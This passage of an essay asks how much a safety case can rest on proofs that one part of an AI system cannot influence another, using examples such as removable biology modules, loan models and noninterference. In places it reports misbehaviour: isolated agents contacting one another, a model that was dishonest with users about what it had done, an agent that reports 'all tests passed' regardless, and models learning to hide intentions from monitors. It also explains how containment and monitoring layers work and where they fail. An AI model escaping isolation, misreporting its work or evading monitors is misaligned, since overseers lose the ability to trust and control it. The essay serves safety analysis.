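Deeper built-in structure seems to reduce capability more, but the evidence is too mixed to establish this pattern. DisCoCirc's score on yes-or-no questions about walking and Steerling-8B's average on general benchmarks can't be compared on a common scale. The other designs differ in size, data and purpose, and Gao and colleagues note that researchers have tested most of them only at small or moderate scale.

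Experiments that change one thing at a time are more informative. Removing the remainder from Guide Labs' test model made it clearly worse. In Yang's experiments with attention masks, isolated blocks hurt predictions much more than sliding windows did. In both cases, performance fell as the designers closed more of the routes information could take.

The loss in capability can be small when the task doesn't need the routes that the structure removes. FlexOlmo, for example, lost little by keeping each owner's data strictly separate. DisCoCirc restricts almost all routes but lost no accuracy on its stories, because its wires follow the people whose movements determine the answer. The loss seems to depend less on how deep the structure goes than on how much the task needs the missing routes.

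A direct test would train otherwise identical transformers on the same data, varying only the depth of the concept layer and whether the remainder is included. Guide Labs' experiment comes closest, but it covers only the final layer of a model with about 1.5 billion parameters.

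## How much of a safety argument a no-influence guarantee can carry

Suppose a developer's model has a removable module trained on dangerous biology, like those that modular pretraining produces. Vetted researchers use the whole model, and the public uses a version without the module. The developer has accepted some loss of capability so that it can prove the module cannot affect the answers the public gets.

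The safety case for the public version has to reach a different conclusion, which is that the product will not give serious help to someone making a biological weapon. Getting there from the proof takes four premises:

1. The diagram shows every way in which the module could affect a public answer.
2. The software that answers the public matches the diagram.
3. No channel outside the diagram connects the module to the public.
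4. The dangerous knowledge is only in the module.

Suppose the safety team puts the chance of error at 2% for the diagram, 1% for the software, 3% for outside channels and 30% for the location of the knowledge. The chance that at least one of these four premises is false could then be as high as 36%, so the probability that all four hold is at least 64%. Perfect evidence about the diagram, the software and the channels would raise that minimum only to 70%. If any premise is false, the argument no longer shows that the product is safe, though the product may still be safe.

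### How each premise can fail

A diagram of the public version alone doesn't contain the module, so the proof looks trivial. But the public version's weights came from training, and the module may have affected them. For example, developers often use one model to write training examples for another. If the full model writes examples for the public one, the complete diagram looks like this:

```
        public answer
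              |
       [ public model ]
          |        |
      question   weights
                   |
               [ train ]
                |     |
        other data   examples
                        |
                  [ full model ]
                    |        |
                prompts    module
```

The module can now influence the public answer. The developer can avoid this by finishing and freezing the public model before training the module.

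The software may also differ from the diagram. A backup server might load the full model by mistake, or an update might reverse the setting that switches the module off. Leaving the module's weights out of the public servers' files is safer than relying on a switch. A developer that uses a switch can test it by filling the module with NaN, the value computers use for undefined results such as 0/0. Almost any calculation that uses NaN returns NaN, even multiplication by zero, so an answer that depended on the module would usually become obvious nonsense. This test finds mistakes only on the servers and requests tested.

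Channels outside the diagram are harder to rule out, because a diagram shows only the connections its designers thought to include. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in July 2026.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the company's response. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access, inside several layers of isolation, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out or contact agents they should not be able to reach. These tests are demanding, but if the models find no way out, the result is still only observed no-influence. A discard proof is equally valid for weak and strong models, but the premise that no outside channel exists becomes harder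 to defend as models get better at finding routes their designers missed.

The biology module's answers could also reach the public through people. A vetted researcher might post them on a website, where the public version could retrieve them if it can search the web.

The weakest premise is probably that the hazardous knowledge lies only in the module. After Jin and colleagues deleted the experts meant to hold hazardous biology, much of that knowledge remained elsewhere in the model. A user can also paste a scientific paper into the prompt and ask for help with it. In both cases, the reply may be dangerous even though the module has no influence on it.

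### Other inputs can carry the same information

Lending discrimination is a familiar example of the same problem. A bank can leave gender out of its model, but the model may still be able to infer it from other inputs. Suppose the bank holds five facts about each applicant, such as whether they have taken a career break, and each fact alone points to the right gender 80% of the time. If the errors are independent, the majority of the five is right about 94% of the time. A model trained to predict past decisions could learn to use this combination without anyone intending it.

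Let b be gender, a the other inputs and c the decision. The missing path from b to c guarantees that c = g(a), so two applicants who differ only in their recorded gender get the same decision. It does not guarantee that men and women get loans at the same rate. Equal rates require c to be statistically independent of b, and the missing path guarantees this only if a is also independent of b.

Information theory gives a more general limit. Let I(x; y) measure how much knowing x reduces uncertainty about y. Because the model computes c from a alone,

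I(c; b) ≤ I(a; b).

The decision cannot contain more information about gender than the other inputs do. If those inputs contain almost none, removing the path from gender to the decision is nearly enough to keep gender from affecting it, either directly or through the other inputs. But the decision could still depend heavily on gender if the other inputs predict it with 94% accuracy. An auditor therefore has to use the data to measure how well the remaining inputs predict the excluded one, because the diagram doesn't show this.

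Estimating what can be inferred from the remaining inputs is easier for a table with ten columns than for a language model. In the biology case, those inputs include textbooks, chemistry papers and whatever the user types. The developer would have to estimate how much of the dangerous knowledge a capable model could work out from them, and better models can probably work out more.

### A true statement about the model, with the wrong label

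Tull and colleagues distinguish "M-type" questions, which concern only the model, from "W-type" questions, which concern the world it models. In one of their examples, a model predicts a person's stroke risk from age, profession, exercise habits and body mass index (BMI). It predicts a 15% risk for one person, which is exactly right for people with those features, and LIME scores how much each feature contributed to the prediction. Tull and colleagues say it would be foolish to choose a treatment from these scores. Exercising more may also change the person's BMI, and the model may have learned a correlation that isn't causal.

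A missing path can mislead people in the same way. If the designer had left BMI out of the model, it could not affect the prediction, but losing weight might still change a person's risk of stroke.

The loan example is subtler because the model is itself part of the world. A bank's model uses an applicant's age, salary, capital, open loans and number of pets. A rejected applicant learns that a salary £5,000 higher and two pets would have secured the loan. This correctly describes how the bank decides, so an applicant could exploit it by getting pets. But the pets would not make the applicant any more likely to repay. A no-influence proof can therefore support a claim about the bank's decisions, but a claim about who will default requires knowledge of the world.

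Even a claim about decisions needs accurate labels. The biology developer probably used a classifier to choose the documents for the module, so a wire labelled "dangerous biology" carries only documents that the classifier flagged. If the training data contained 100,000 dangerous documents and the classifier found 95% of them, the other 5,000 went into the rest of the model. The proof remains valid for the flagged documents, but the label makes it look like a proof about all the dangerous ones.

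Mislabelling can also happen gradually. A developer might add a field called "customer's preferred language" so that a model can reply in French or German. If the field accepts free text, someone will eventually use it for other notes. Limiting the field to a menu of 20 languages would keep its contents much closer to its label.

### Deception is not a missing path

Many of the behaviours people fear most in advanced AI do not consist of one part of a model affecting another when it shouldn't. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model was not always honest with users about what it had done, according to press reports quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. It is hard to say which connection between parts a designer should have removed to prevent this dishonesty.

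A no-influence guarantee could cover the path from what the user hopes to hear to what the model reports. But the model learns those hopes from the same request that tells it what to do, and a good report depends on that request. Removing the path also might not make the report honest. An agent that always reports "all tests passed" satisfies every no-influence claim about its report, because nothing affects the report. An honest report has to depend on what happened in the right way, and showing that some other influence is absent cannot establish that it does.

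Deception also requires ordinary abilities, such as predicting what someone will believe, planning ahead and choosing words carefully. A good teacher uses the same abilities, so removing any of them from a model would damage its honest answers too.

A no-influence guarantee can still make deception easier to discover. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends keeping records of agents' activity in write-once storage. An agent's later actions then cannot alter the earlier record, much as a causal mask stops later tokens from affecting earlier positions. Investigators can check the agent's account against the record. This helps only if the record was accurate from the start and someone examines it.

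### What assurance should rest on

Supporters of "guaranteed safe AI" want much stronger proofs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be probabilistic, such as an upper limit on the chance of a harmful outcome.

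In the biology case, the specification might limit the chance that the public version helps someone cause an outbreak. The world model would have to cover what people do with the answers, what they already know, and which laboratories they can use. A proof that the module has no influence would contribute one step to the safety argument by letting the verifier ignore the module, but it would not establish anything about the rest of the model.

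Critics doubt that anyone can build adequate world models for problems like this. In his 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that a proof applies to symbols, and that connecting those symbols to physical systems such as human bodies takes detailed measurements and models that nobody has. Supporters can reply that their guarantee is explicitly relative to the world model, so people at least know which assumptions to check. That is an advantage, but it doesn't make the assumptions about an outbreak easier to check.

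A no-influence guarantee claims less, so it avoids much of this difficulty. It needs a correct description of a computer system, not of human biology. If the specification also concerns only the computer system, such as a requirement that one customer's files never affect another customer's replies, the proof could establish most of what the verifier has to show.

Other researchers doubt that any single method will provide very high confidence that an AI is safe. Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, argues that neither studying a model's internals nor testing its behaviour is likely to provide such confidence for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He suggests high reliability might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, says he used to see interpretability as a realistic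 route to that standard. Wiblin, who interviewed him, reports that Nanda now thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead.

One of Nanda's reasons is that it is hard to prove a negative. A researcher who finds no circuit for deception may have missed it, and nobody knows whether understanding 99% of a model would be enough. A reader of the essay suggested that a developer who understood 99.9% could run only that part, which resembles deploying a recovered diagram in place of the network. Another reader replied that existing explanations address only tiny parts of a model and account for at most about 20–50% of those parts.

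Structural no-influence doesn't have this weakness, because the proof follows from the wiring and doesn't require searching the weights for a hidden circuit. But Nanda also thinks it implausible to be highly confident about any complex property of a complex system in unpredictable situations. The proof is compatible with his argument because it only covers a simple property, whether a path exists in a diagram. His argument does cast doubt on the safety case built around the proof, which has to show that an assistant is safe for the public, a complex property.

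He recommends combining many imperfect safeguards, ideally ones that fail for different reasons. Suppose a monitor misses 10% of dangerous answers and a second safeguard also misses 10%. If their failures are independent, 1% get past both, but if they fail on the same answers, 10% do. On this view, a removable module is a useful safeguard to combine with a monitor. The module might fail because of a mislabelled document or a misconfigured server, while the monitor is more likely to miss a disguised answer. The two could still fail together if the same classifier chose the module's documents and later served as the monitor.

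OpenAI's position is similar in practice, though more hopeful about safety cases. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. thezvi was unsure whether the proposals would be enough, but thought fully implementing them would put the industry far ahead of current practice.

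According to The Indian Express, the guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, but not the deployment of finished models. One of them is very close to a no-influence claim. OpenAI recommends that the automated graders that award rewards should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. Otherwise the model might earn rewards for reasoning that merely looks innocent, and learn to hide its intentions from the monitors that read it. If r is the reasoning and y is the model's answer or action, the designer replaces

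reward = R(r, y) with reward = R(y).

Hiding the reasoning from the grader removes the reasoning's direct effect on the reward. The guarantee is only that the reasoning can't affect the reward except through the answer. The same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer, so rewarding certain answers can change how the model reasons. That is why OpenAI also measures how well monitors can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning, instead of assuming that blind graders have preserved that ability.

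OpenAI said in November that it uses several layers of protection so that it doesn't depend on any one. During training it relies more on isolation and monitoring, and as models gain wider access it relies more on their alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. A model needs a safety review before moving to the next stage. Missing paths would fit most naturally into the isolation layer, where they could show that a training run has no connection to the internet, but they would add much less to the evidence about alignment.

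### Where the guarantee is strongest

A no-influence guarantee can provide most of a safety argument when the influence is itself the harm, because the developer doesn't have to show that removing the influence prevents some further danger. Confidentiality, the integrity of instructions and the exclusion of data all fit this description fairly well.

Computer-security researchers have studied confidentiality in these terms since 1982, when Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined "noninterference". One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second can see. If one customer's files cannot affect another customer's replies, the second customer cannot extract those files with any prompt. Proxies also matter less here, because a reply that mentions a fact also found on a public website hasn't revealed the first customer's copy.

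The diagram needs to include everything the other customer can observe. Suppose a company saves computation by storing its work on recent prompts and sharing it between customers. A prompt may get a faster reply if someone else has recently sent the same opening text. The words of the reply don't change, so a proof about the words is still correct, but the delay reveals what another customer sent. Giving each customer separate storage removes this path but makes the service somewhat slower.

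A service sometimes has to reveal a little about a secret. Each rejected PIN at a cash machine rules out one of 10,000 possibilities, so a machine that revealed nothing about the PIN could never check it. Banks limit the number of guesses instead, and a thief who gets three has a 3 in 10,000 chance of finding the PIN. A safety case for such a service needs a bound on how much the secret can influence what the service reveals, and a reason for accepting that much influence.

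The aim of instruction integrity is to stop untrusted text from changing what an agent sets out to do. CaMeL can guarantee that an email adds no steps to the agent's plan, although the email may still supply values that the plan uses. A designer can also restrict those values. If the email can only select one of three meeting times, an attacker can choose the least convenient time but cannot insert an address or a command.

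Excluding data best suits a promise about what a model was trained on. Tests are poor evidence that such a promise was kept, because a model may have learned from a medical scan without ever reproducing it. Suppose a hospital lets a developer train a separate adapter on its scans and later withdraws permission. If the adapter was the only part trained on them, and nobody used its outputs to train anything else, deleting it removes the scans' influence completely. The developer can support this with a list of the files used in each training run. Private scans are a favourable case because few copies exist elsewhere. The promise is much harder to keep for a popular web page, since the developer would have to find every copy and paraphrase of it in the training data.
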